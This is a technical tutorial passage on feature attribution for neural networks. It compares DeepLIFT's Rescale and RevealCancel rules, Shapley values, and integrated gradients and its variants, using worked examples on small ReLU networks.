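C(x_i, S_c) = (x_i − x_i⁰)·Σ_paths (product of the weights) × (product of g)

with g = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) at each nonlinearity

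This is the path formula for the gradient, with g in place of the local derivative f′(z), multiplied by the pixel's difference from the reference. The chain rule has the same form for multipliers as for derivatives, so to prove this we only need to compare the factors. At a weighted sum, the multiplier and the derivative both equal the weight. At a nonlinearity, the multiplier is g by definition.

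The same formula describes several methods, which differ in the factor they use at a ReLU. Gradient-times-input uses the slope at the image, f′(z). LRP uses f(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the reference and the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network instead of each unit's slope separately, and its results sometimes differ from DeepLIFT's.

In practice, the formula means that a programmer can leave the network as it is and override the backward step of its nonlinearities. For a single ReLU the override amounts to this:

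```
def relu_backward(grad_out, z, z_ref):
    delta_in = z - z_ref
    delta_out = relu(z) - relu(z_ref)
    if abs(delta_in) < 1e-10:
        return grad_out * relu_derivative(z)
    return grad_out * (delta_out / delta_in)
```

For Network A, the function receives 0.2 from above and returns 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.133. Ordinary backpropagation then multiplies this by the weights 1 and 2. The last step, outside the function, multiplies the results by the pixel differences.

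Captum uses this approach, putting the image and the reference into the same batch so that each ReLU's values for both are available when the backward pass reaches it. If no reference is given, it uses zeros. The override makes DeepLIFT available for many more kinds of network than the original software supports, but it covers only the Rescale rule. RevealCancel is hard to implement this way, and according to the kundajelab documentation, none of the common override-based tools support it.

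Overriding gradients can also cause problems. Captum stores one set of values for each ReLU module, so it stops with an error if a network uses the same module twice. Captum's original mechanism attaches only to modules, so if the network's code called ReLU as a plain function, the ReLU would keep its ordinary derivative and block the signal whenever it was inactive, without raising an error. The current code also intercepts common functions.

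Checking completeness can reveal faults like this. The documentation for Captum's *DeepLift* describes an option that also returns the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. A large gap reliably indicates that something has gone wrong. If the override failed on Network A, for example, the attributions would be (0, 0) and the gap would be 0.4.

### Why the target should be a logit

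Completeness becomes a drawback when the output has a ceiling. Classifiers with only two classes often end in a sigmoid function, which turns a logit y into a probability:

σ(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y))

Shrikumar and colleagues consider a logit y = x1 + x2 with a reference of 0 for both inputs. The probability at the reference is 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5, and the contributions of x1 and x2 must add up to that rise.

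| x1 | x2 | Contributions to the probability | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (50, 0) |
| 100 | 100 | (0.25, 0.25) | (100, 100) |

x1 doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but its contribution to the probability halves because x2 now contributes too. Someone comparing the two images would wrongly conclude that x1 mattered less in the second. Contributions to the logit do not have this problem, so Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit.

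Using the logit as the target only avoids attenuation from the final nonlinearity. The same attenuation can happen inside the network. In Network B, i1 contributes 1 at (1, 0) but only 0.5 at (1, 1), because there it shares the credit with i2. Any complete and symmetric method must split the credit this way, so attributions in a saturated network measure an input's share of the credit, not the strength of its evidence on its own.

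With more than two classes, using the logit brings back a problem that the softmax had taken care of. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the decision, yet it gets a positive attribution for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the pixel's mean contribution over all n classes:

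C′(x, S_c) = C(x, S_c) − (1/n)·Σ_k C(x, S_k)

If a pixel contributes 3, 2 and 1 to the logits of three classes, its corrected contributions are 1, 0 and −1. If it contributes 2 to each, its corrected contributions are all 0. The corrected contributions for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the average change across all the classes' logits.

Computed directly, this takes a backward pass for every class. The 2016 paper has a cheaper way, which is to subtract the mean over classes from the weights that lead into the logits:

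w̄_c = w_c − (1/n)·Σ_k w_k

The softmax probabilities stay the same, and a single backward pass then gives the corrected attributions.

The correction gives every rival class the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and a patch of grey fur contributes 3 to "wolf", 3 to "husky" and nothing to the rest. Subtracting the mean of 0.006 leaves the fur with a score of 2.994 for "husky", even if the only question was whether the animal was a husky or a wolf. To compare just those two classes, one can subtract the contributions to "wolf" from those to "husky", which gives the fur a score of 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used such a difference between two classes in their tests on handwritten digits.

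### The 2016 and 2017 versions

The 2016 paper now opens with a note that it describes an older version of DeepLIFT and refers readers to the 2017 paper. Both papers treat a single ReLU the same way, although only the 2017 paper uses the name "Rescale rule". Results from the 2016 version therefore still apply to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which is the version in Captum.

The older paper includes several things that the newer one leaves out. Besides the rules for max-pooling and maxout units, it has a rule for products of two activations, which some networks use to let one unit control another. It also has an adjustment for DNA sequences, which are encoded with a 1 for the letter present at each position and a 0 for the other three. The adjustment subtracts the mean of the four weights at each position from those weights and adds it to the bias, which leaves the network's output unchanged.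 In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues instead used a reference containing the expected frequency of each letter.

SHAP, a later library based on Shapley values, includes an extension of DeepLIFT called Deep SHAP that uses many references instead of one. Its attributions add up to the difference between the output on the image and the average output on the references.

The main addition in 2017 was to treat positive and negative contributions separately. DeepLIFT splits every difference into a positive and a negative part, Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻, and keeps a multiplier for each. The split affects the attributions only with the RevealCancel rule, because the two multipliers are always equal with the Linear and Rescale rules.

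## The RevealCancel rule for contributions that cancel

Many units receive some contributions that raise their pre-activation and others that lower it. The Rescale rule applies the same multiplier to both kinds, which can hide an input that the output depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

o = min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

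For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU's pre-activation and activation both rise from 0 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1. Input i1 contributes 3 to the output directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Input i2 contributes −1 × 1 × (−1) = 1 through the ReLU, so Rescale attributes the entire change in output to i2.

Gradient-times-input gives the same result, because the gradient at (3, 1) is (0, 1). Integrated gradients does too, because the gradient is (0, 1) along the whole line from the reference to the input.

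Yet the output depends on both inputs, since it would be 0 if either were 0. The Rescale rule misses this because it ignores how the effect of i2 depends on i1. Input i2 lowers the ReLU's activation by 1 only because i1 has activated the unit. If i1 were 0, the unit would output 0 with or without i2.

The credit also shifts abruptly from one input to the other. At (1.01, 1) the Rescale rule gives (0, 1), but at (0.99, 1) it gives (0.99, 0). At (3, 1), occlusion gives each input a credit of 1, but the total is then twice the actual rise in the output.

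### Averaging over two orders

RevealCancel adds up the positive contributions to a unit's pre-activation, Δz⁺, and the negative ones, Δz⁻. It then calculates a separate effect on the activation for each sum:

Δa⁺ = ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δa⁻ = ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

In each line, the left bracket is the effect of adding that part first, and the right bracket is the effect of adding it after the other part. The two multipliers are Δa⁺/Δz⁺ and Δa⁻/Δz⁻. Δa⁺ and Δa⁻ always add up to Δa, so the attributions remain complete.

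In the min network at (3, 1), i1 supplies Δz⁺ = 3 and i2 supplies Δz⁻ = −1, with z⁰ = 0:

Δa⁺ = ½·(3 − 0) + ½·(2 − 0) = 2.5

Δa⁻ = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(2 − 3) = −0.5

The ReLU has a weight of −1 to the output, so input i1 gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and i2 gets 0.5. For any two positive inputs, the rule gives each half of the smaller value, so the credit no longer jumps when one input overtakes the other.

RevealCancel also removes the jump in attributions that the Rescale rule leaves for ReLU(x1 − x2). With x2 fixed at 5, the RevealCancel attributions go from (2.495, −2.495) at x1 = 4.99 to (2.51, −2.5) at x1 = 5.01. Over the same change, the Rescale attributions go from (0, 0) to (5.01, −5).

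If all the contributions to a unit have the same sign, RevealCancel gives the same result as the Rescale rule. In Network A at (−1, −1) and Network B at (1, 1), both inputs lower the hidden unit's pre-activation, so the attributions stay the same.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes an R package, compares RevealCancel's separation of positive and negative parts with the αβ-rule of LRP. The user chooses α and β in advance, while RevealCancel calculates the size of each part's effect from the nonlinearity.

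### Shapley values

The averaging over orders comes from the Shapley value, which the previous section used to check how DeepLIFT divides the drop in Network A. For a function F with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = (1/n!)·Σ_orders [F(i and all inputs before it) − F(all inputs before it)]

Here F(...) means the output when the listed inputs have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. In the min network, the input that changes first has no effect because the other is still 0, and the one that changes second raises the output by 1. Each input changes second in one of the two orders, so both Shapley values are 0.5, the same as with RevealCancel.

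Setting absent inputs to their reference values is one way to compute Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey also describe another, which averages the output over plausible values of the absent inputs, given the values of those present. They note that the two methods can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

The exact calculation is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000! orders, and that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also warn that the calculation mixes pixels from the image and the reference. These mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's outputs on them could distort the attributions.

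"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" considers it "somewhat subjective" whether to prefer equal shares for the min function or the answer from integrated gradients, which credits only the smaller input, called the critical variable. That answer describes sensitivity, since the smaller input is the only one worth raising if the aim is a higher output. As an account of where the rise from 0 to 1 came from, the answer (0, 1) depends on changing both inputs together. If i2 changes first and i1 second, the output rises only while i1 is changing, so i1 would get all the credit. With no reason to favour either order, equal shares seem the better measure of contribution.

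### How DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2016) showed in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that DeepLIFT's attributions are the Shapley values of a linearized version of the network. They used this connection in their SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), to develop a method that calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's multipliers.

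*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explains the two rules by how they group a unit's inputs. The Rescale rule puts all the inputs in one group, which gets the whole change in activation. RevealCancel forms a positive and a negative group and calculates their exact Shapley values. Both rules then divide each group's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the pre-activation.

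More groups would bring the result at each unit closer to the Shapley values, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Two groups require evaluating the nonlinearity at four points, and ten groups would require evaluating it at 1,024.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference in terms of interactions, which are effects that occur only when several inputs change together. In the min network, the positive part alone would raise the ReLU's activation by 3, the negative part alone would change nothing, and together they raise it by 2. The interaction is therefore 2 − 3 − 0 = −1. RevealCancel gives half of it to each part, so the positive part again gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the negative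 part gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

Within a group, RevealCancel divides interactions as the Rescale rule does, while Shapley values divide them equally among the inputs involved. The proof relies on a Taylor series, which a ReLU does not have at its threshold. The halving between groups doesn't depend on the Taylor series, because it follows from the formulas for Δa⁺ and Δa⁻.

The min network is an easy case because its only nonlinear unit has one positive and one negative input. In general, RevealCancel can differ from the Shapley values for two reasons. One is that it groups inputs with the same sign, which is why it leaves Network A's contributions at (−0.133, −0.267), although the Shapley values are (−0.1, −0.3).

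The other is that the calculation at one unit doesn't take account of cancellation at the units below. Consider two ReLUs in a row:

h = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = ReLU(h − 1)

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), h is 2 and y is 1. RevealCancel divides h into 2.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, as before. The next unit receives only the net change of 2, which is positive, so it has a single group with a multiplier of ½. The final attributions are 1.25 and −0.25. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because their calculation includes the case where x2 stays at 0, which gives an h of 3 and a y of 2.

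| Example (reference (0, 0)) | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(i1, i2) at (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Network A at (−1, −1) | (−0.133, −0.267) | (−0.133, −0.267) | (−0.1, −0.3) |
| Network B at (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) at (5.01, 5) | (5.01, −5) | (2.51, −2.5) | (2.51, −2.5) |
| Two ReLUs in a row at (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.25, −0.25) | (1.5, −0.5) |

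In the bottom row, the Rescale rule happens to match the Shapley values and RevealCancel does not, even though RevealCancel was meant to approximate them better. The two-ReLU network computes the same function as the single unit ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), for which RevealCancel gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5. RevealCancel's attributions can therefore depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

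### How close the approximation is

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on the single unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100). They drew 100 inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, used a reference of zero, and calculated the exact Shapley values. The Rescale rule's results were much further from these values than those of a new variant of RevealCancel, which appears to split the contributions at their mean instead of at zero. The original RevealCancel was only slightly worse than the variant. But a test on a single unit cannot show how errors build up over many layers. Chen and colleagues also called for more tests of RevealCancel.

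*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT as a biased estimate because of its chain rule and its approximations at each unit. Repeating the calculation would not reduce the resulting error. DASP, an alternative from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019), had lower bias in experiments, but it runs the network at least once per input.

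Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, avoided most of the accumulated error by stopping DeepLIFT at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. They used it to score each filter's activation map, which shows where in the image that filter responds. For 500 photographs from each of three collections, they estimated the Shapley values of these maps from 10,000 random orders per photograph.

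Jung and Oh used the Rescale rule because it is easy to implement. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. But a method that removes one map at a time also scored between 0.89 and 0.97. The maps therefore probably interact little in the final layers, which makes this an easy test for DeepLIFT.

### When cancellation is only noise

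RevealCancel can assign contributions at a unit whose output has not changed at all. Suppose a ReLU has a pre-activation of −3 on the reference, and the image adds contributions of +5 and −4. The pre-activation on the image is −2, so the unit is inactive on both. The Rescale rule gives both contributions 0. RevealCancel gives

Δa⁺ = ½·[f(2) − f(−3)] + ½·[f(−2) − f(−7)] = ½·2 + ½·0 = 1

Δa⁻ = ½·[f(−7) − f(−3)] + ½·[f(−2) − f(2)] = ½·0 + ½·(−2) = −1

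These values come from the only case in which the unit would be active, when the +5 is present without the −4. If the positive part were only +2, it could not activate the unit by itself, and RevealCancel would also give 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues added a special case to the Linear rule so that contributions that cancel can still be passed further back. The unit's net change is 0, so it belongs to neither the positive nor the negative group of the next layer. A multiplier of 0 would satisfy completeness but lose the +1 and the −1, so the special case sends half of the unit's weight through each group.

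The +1 and −1 are informative if the two contributions come from separate things in the image. For example, in a unit that detects balls, a round shape might contribute +5 and a handle beside it −4, because the handle suggests a cup. The −1 correctly shows that the handle kept the unit from being active, which the Rescale rule would miss.

The same numbers can also be meaningless. An edge filter has positive and negative weights, and on a plain bright wall the positive weights might contribute +5 and the negative ones −4. The unit is correctly inactive because there is no edge. Both contributions come from the same even brightness, so the +5 would hardly ever occur without the −4. RevealCancel would still assign +1 and −1 to the pixels in that patch, and would do the same at every position along the wall. These values cancel at each unit, so a completeness check would not detect the problem.

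To limit such noise, Shrikumar and colleagues combined the two rules in a network that classified DNA sequences. The convolutional layers probably detected motifs, the short patterns of letters to which particular proteins bind. An inactive detector may have found only a weak chance match, so they used the Rescale rule in these layers. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained two particular motifs, which resembles the min function because neither motif is enough alone. They used RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where the network could combine the motifs.

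The combination produced less noise than using RevealCancel in every layer. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. The best rule for each layer therefore depends on the network and the task.

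## Averaging the gradient along a path with integrated gradients

DeepLIFT needs a rule for every kind of unit. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses only ordinary gradients and leaves the network as it is. It computes the gradient at many blends of the reference and the photograph, averages the results, and multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from the reference:

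IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i⁰)·∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at x⁰ + α·(x − x⁰)] dα

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the reference x⁰ to 1 at the photograph x. With a black reference, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x_i⁰)·(1/m)·Σ_k [∂F/∂x_i at x⁰ + (k/m)·(x − x⁰)], for k = 1 to m

If m = 1, the only point is the photograph, and with an all-zero reference the result is gradient-times-input. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. DeepLIFT takes much less computation because it needs only a single backward pass.

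### Why the attributions are complete

Let h(α) be the output at the point α on the line. As α increases, each pixel changes at a constant rate of x_i − x_i⁰, so the chain rule gives

h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i⁰)·∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x⁰). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but isolated jumps do not affect an integral. The proof fails only if the path runs along a boundary where a unit switches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so the function has no gradient there and its integrated gradients are undefined. Software would still return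 an answer, but it would depend on how the code computes the maximum. If the ReLU derivative is set to 0 at z = 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives all the credit to x2, while ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1.

### Network A and Network B

On the line from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the pre-activation in Network A is 2 − 3α. The unit is active for the first two thirds of the path, where the gradient is (0.2, 0.4), and inactive for the rest, where the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient is therefore (0.133, 0.267). Both inputs change by −1, so their attributions are −0.133 and −0.267, which add up to −0.4, the change in the output.

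In Network B, the unit is active for the first half of the path to (1, 1), and each input gets 0.5. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same values for both networks.

The two methods always agree in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In the first hidden layer, z changes at a constant rate along the path, so the Rescale multiplier equals the fraction of the path on which the unit passes the gradient. In later layers, pre-activations can rise and fall unevenly, so the methods can differ. Experiments are needed to measure how much they differ on trained classifiers.

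For network A, the numerical sum converges as the number of steps increases. The attributions add up to 0 with one step, −0.36 with 5, −0.39 with 20 and −0.396 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding steps if the gap is too large.

### The sensitivity and implementation-invariance axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust the available tests of attribution methods. If a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the network, and tests that alter the image can add errors. They therefore started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

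Their sensitivity axiom restates the earlier requirement for an image that differs from the reference in only one input. If the output changes, that input must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this axiom, as Network B showed. In the one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope along the path from 0 to x = 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the difference of 2, which gives the correct total of 1. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom in general because unchanged inputs have a difference of 0 and get no attribution, so the changed input gets the whole change in output.

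A companion axiom requires zero attribution for any input that does not affect the function's output. Integrated gradients satisfies this too, since the gradient with respect to such an input is zero everywhere.

The other main axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, however different they are inside. Integrated gradients satisfies it because equal functions have equal gradients.

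### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance with two small networks:

Network C: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Network D: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, because the pre-activations of their outer units differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

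The path from the reference to the input consists of the points (3α, α). Both networks output 0 on the first half. On the second half, the output is 2α − 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient over the whole path is therefore (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the differences between the input and the reference, 3 and 1, gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

In Network C, both inner ReLUs have a Rescale multiplier of 1. The outer pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 and the activation from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is ½. DeepLIFT attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x1 and −1 × ½ = −0.5 to x2. In Network D, the pre-activation of the unit for x1 rises from −1 to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer pre-activation rises from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 1. DeepLIFT attributes 3 × 2/3 = 2 to x1 and −1 to x2.

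| Method | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Gradient-times-input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The difference comes from the threshold of 1. Network D subtracts it from x1 alone, while Network C subtracts it after combining the inputs, where the Rescale rule scales down both contributions. RevealCancel gives the same attributions for both networks, but it is not invariant in general, as the example of two ReLUs in a row showed.

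Sundararajan and colleagues say the violation occurs because the chain rule fails for ratios of finite differences. Their formula for this is mistaken, because the middle differences cancel and the chain rule does hold along a single chain of units. The trouble arises at units with several inputs, where a rule must divide one change among the inputs.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also claims that LRP violates implementation invariance. This is true of a version that leaves the biases out of the denominator, which gives the same two answers as the Rescale rule. With the biases included, basic LRP equals gradient-times-input in a ReLU network, so it satisfies implementation invariance, but its attributions sum to 2, which violates completeness.

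### Should attribution ignore how a network is built?

The argument for the axiom is that many different sets of weights can produce the same function, and the set that training reaches may depend on its random start. A doctor reading a saliency map of a scan would not want the map to depend on which set the network happened to learn.

DeepLIFT's answer of (2, −1) for Network D correctly describes what the two inner units pass to the outer one, which matters to an engineer who wants to edit or remove hidden units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes implementation invariance in its definitions but accepts that methods without it are conceivable. The axiom seems right for a map meant to show how pixels affected the output, but wrong for an account of the network's internal workings.

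Even for pixels, it guarantees less than it may seem to, because it covers only functions that are exactly equal. Suppose Network B gets an additional term:

10·ReLU(i1 − i2 + 0.001) − 10·ReLU(i1 − i2 − 0.001)

This term is always between 0 and 0.02, so the output hardly changes. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where i1 = i2, the term has a gradient of (10, −10). The integrated gradients change from (0.5, 0.5) to (10.5, −9.5), and so do the Rescale attributions. RevealCancel, which is not implementation invariant, gives about (0.51, 0.49).

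### Why a straight line?

Any smooth path from the reference to the image gives complete attributions, but different paths divide the total differently. For example, the Shapley values for Network A are the average of the attributions from two paths that change the inputs one at a time, in opposite orders.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable inputs with equal values. They also claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy four axioms, among them completeness and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later papers contain counterexamples to both claims, and they give corrected versions. One correction adds an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from the reference to the image. The methods that satisfy all the axioms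 are then averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. Among methods that use a single such path, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs equally and is unaffected by a change in an input's units.

The corrected theorems do not rule out Shapley values, which are also averages over such paths. Integrated gradients has the practical advantage of needing only one path.

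### The flat part of the path in Inception-v3

In Network A, the last third of the path adds nothing to the attributions because the only hidden unit is inactive there and the output is flat. In a large network, the gradient can be nonzero even where the output barely changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, followed the "harvester" logit of Inception-v3, a photograph classifier, on the path from a grey reference to a photograph of a harvester. The logit rose mostly over the first third of the path and then stayed almost constant. The gradient was largest during the rise but remained well above zero afterwards.

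This is possible because a flat output only requires the terms (x_i − x_i⁰)·∂F/∂x_i to add up to zero. Individual terms can still be large, like the 10 and −10 in the altered version of Network B. Checking completeness does not reveal them because they cancel in the total, but they appear in the map as bright positive and negative pixels.

To measure the effect, Miglani and colleagues split each path at the point α* where the logit first reached 90% of its total change. They computed integrated gradients separately for the two parts, using 2,500 photographs and 200 steps per photograph.

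| Classifier | Average α* | Size of late part ÷ size of early part | Similarity of early part to full map | Similarity of late part to full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three classifiers, the part of the path that accounts for only 10% of the change in the logit dominates the map, as measured by the Euclidean norm of the attributions. In Inception-v3, the early and late maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.26, so the two parts of the path produce substantially different maps. The late maps also look noisier in the examples shown.

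Miglani and colleagues' correction, Split IG, keeps only the early part. They tested it by greying out the highest-ranked pixels, then the lowest-ranked ones, and measuring the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means a better ranking. In Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early part, 0.249 for the full map and 0.157 for the late part. The order was the same in the other two classifiers. The early maps also changed less when they added slight noise to the photographs. However, the greyed-out pixels had the same value as the reference, so the test may favour gradients computed close to it.

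Split IG can also discard real effects. For the function x1 − ReLU(x2 − 1), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), the output rises to 1 by the middle of the path and then stays there, because x2 cancels any further rise from x1. Integrated gradients gives (2, −1), which correctly shows that x2 held the output down. Split IG gives (0.9, 0), which omits the effect of x2. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradient along the path and comparing both maps, which is safer than always using the early part of the path.

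They used the logit as the output. Using the class probability instead can suppress the gradients late in the path, because the probability's gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. This does not happen if the probability levels off well below 1.

### Other weights and other paths

Split IG gives the early part of the path full weight and the late part none. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) generalises this by multiplying the gradient at each point by a chosen weight g(α) before integrating. The resulting attributions are no longer guaranteed to be complete.

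*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws random references from the straight line and averages the resulting maps. It proves that this is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the line by a function that never decreases towards the image. If every point on the line is equally likely, the weight is g(α) = α. For Network A, the attributions are then (−0.044, −0.089), which add up to only a third of the drop in output. This weighting is the opposite of Split IG's, since it gives more weight to the end of the path where Miglani and colleagues found the noisiest gradients.

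Other variants change the path. *EAP-GP* (2025), which looks for the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, found that the straight line can get stuck in saturated regions because it does not depend on the model. It instead uses a path that adapts to the model at each step.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to break an image into layers of decreasing importance, and adds the dominant structures first. It reports cleaner maps with almost no extra computation. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the single image at each point on the path with a probability distribution over images. The distribution contains little information about the pixels at the start and more further along the path. The attributions add up to the change in the average output.

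### When the whole path is flat

In the earlier example from Pramanik and colleagues, integrated gradients gives zero because the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) is inactive along the whole path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). When the gradient is zero everywhere on a path, completeness implies that the output is the same at both ends.

An almost entirely flat path causes a more practical problem. At (2.1, 0), the same unit outputs 0.1. Its pre-activation rises from −4 at the reference to 0.1, so the unit is active only for the last 2.4% of the path. The exact integrated gradients are 0.076 and 0.024. With the usual 20-step sum, only the final point falls in the active stretch, and the total is 0.205, about twice the correct value. If the 20 points lie at the middle of each step, none falls in the active stretch and the total is 0. Comparing the total with the change in output would reveal both errors.

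### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how each step's contribution is divided among the pixels. Their method, ERIG, takes the change in output δF over one step of the path and gives pixel i the share

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the gradient for pixel i and τ is a constant called the temperature. The shares add up to 1, so the attributions are complete. A step on which the output does not change contributes nothing, however large the gradients are, which removes the problem that Miglani and colleagues found. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the pixels with the largest gradients.

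ERIG's main benefit is stability. Myana and colleagues made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest change in the map. For ResNet101, a ReLU classifier, the change was 0.69 with integrated gradients and 0.000086 with ERIG, about 8,000 times smaller. When they measured the change relative to the size of the map and of the alteration, the values were 30.3 for integrated gradients and 1.07 for ERIG, which is only 28 times smaller. Much of the 8,000-fold difference is therefore probably due to the smaller values in ERIG's maps. ERIG was still more stable when they searched for the most damaging alterations instead of drawing them at random, with relative changes for ResNet101 of 117 for integrated gradients and 1.03 for ERIG.

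Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a map that gave every pixel the same share would hardly change. ERIG comes close to equal shares on Network A. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, it gives (−0.196, −0.204), although x2 has twice the weight of x1. If the network had a third input that it ignored, ERIG would give that input −0.130, which violates the axiom that ignored inputs get zero. This happens because exp(0) is 1. Larger gradients would make the shares less equal, but no share would ever be zero.

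On photographs, the maps contain more information than an equal split would. With ResNet101, the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects was 0.16 for ERIG and 0.08 for integrated gradients, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But in tests that removed or restored pixels in order of their attributions, ERIG was only 0.44% better on average than the best competing method. Each step took about 25% longer than with integrated gradients.

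Myana and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the map can change, part of which shrinks as τ increases. The proof requires the gradient to change smoothly, which it doesn't in ReLU networks, so for these the bound applies only to a slightly blurred version of the function. The guarantee weakens as the blurring decreases, because the limit on how fast the gradient can change grows in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the width of the blur. The evidence for ReLU networks is therefore mainly experimental.

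Squaring the gradient also removes its sign. In Network C at (3, 1), the gradient is (1, −1) wherever the output rises, so ERIG gives both inputs 0.5 at any temperature, even though x2 lowered the output. Myana and colleagues tested a version that restores the sign at each step. On ResNet101, this raised the overlap with objects from 0.16 to 0.25, but the signed version did worse on stability and in the pixel tests. It also loses completeness, since its attributions for Network C are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0, while the output rose by 1.

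## Choosing the reference image

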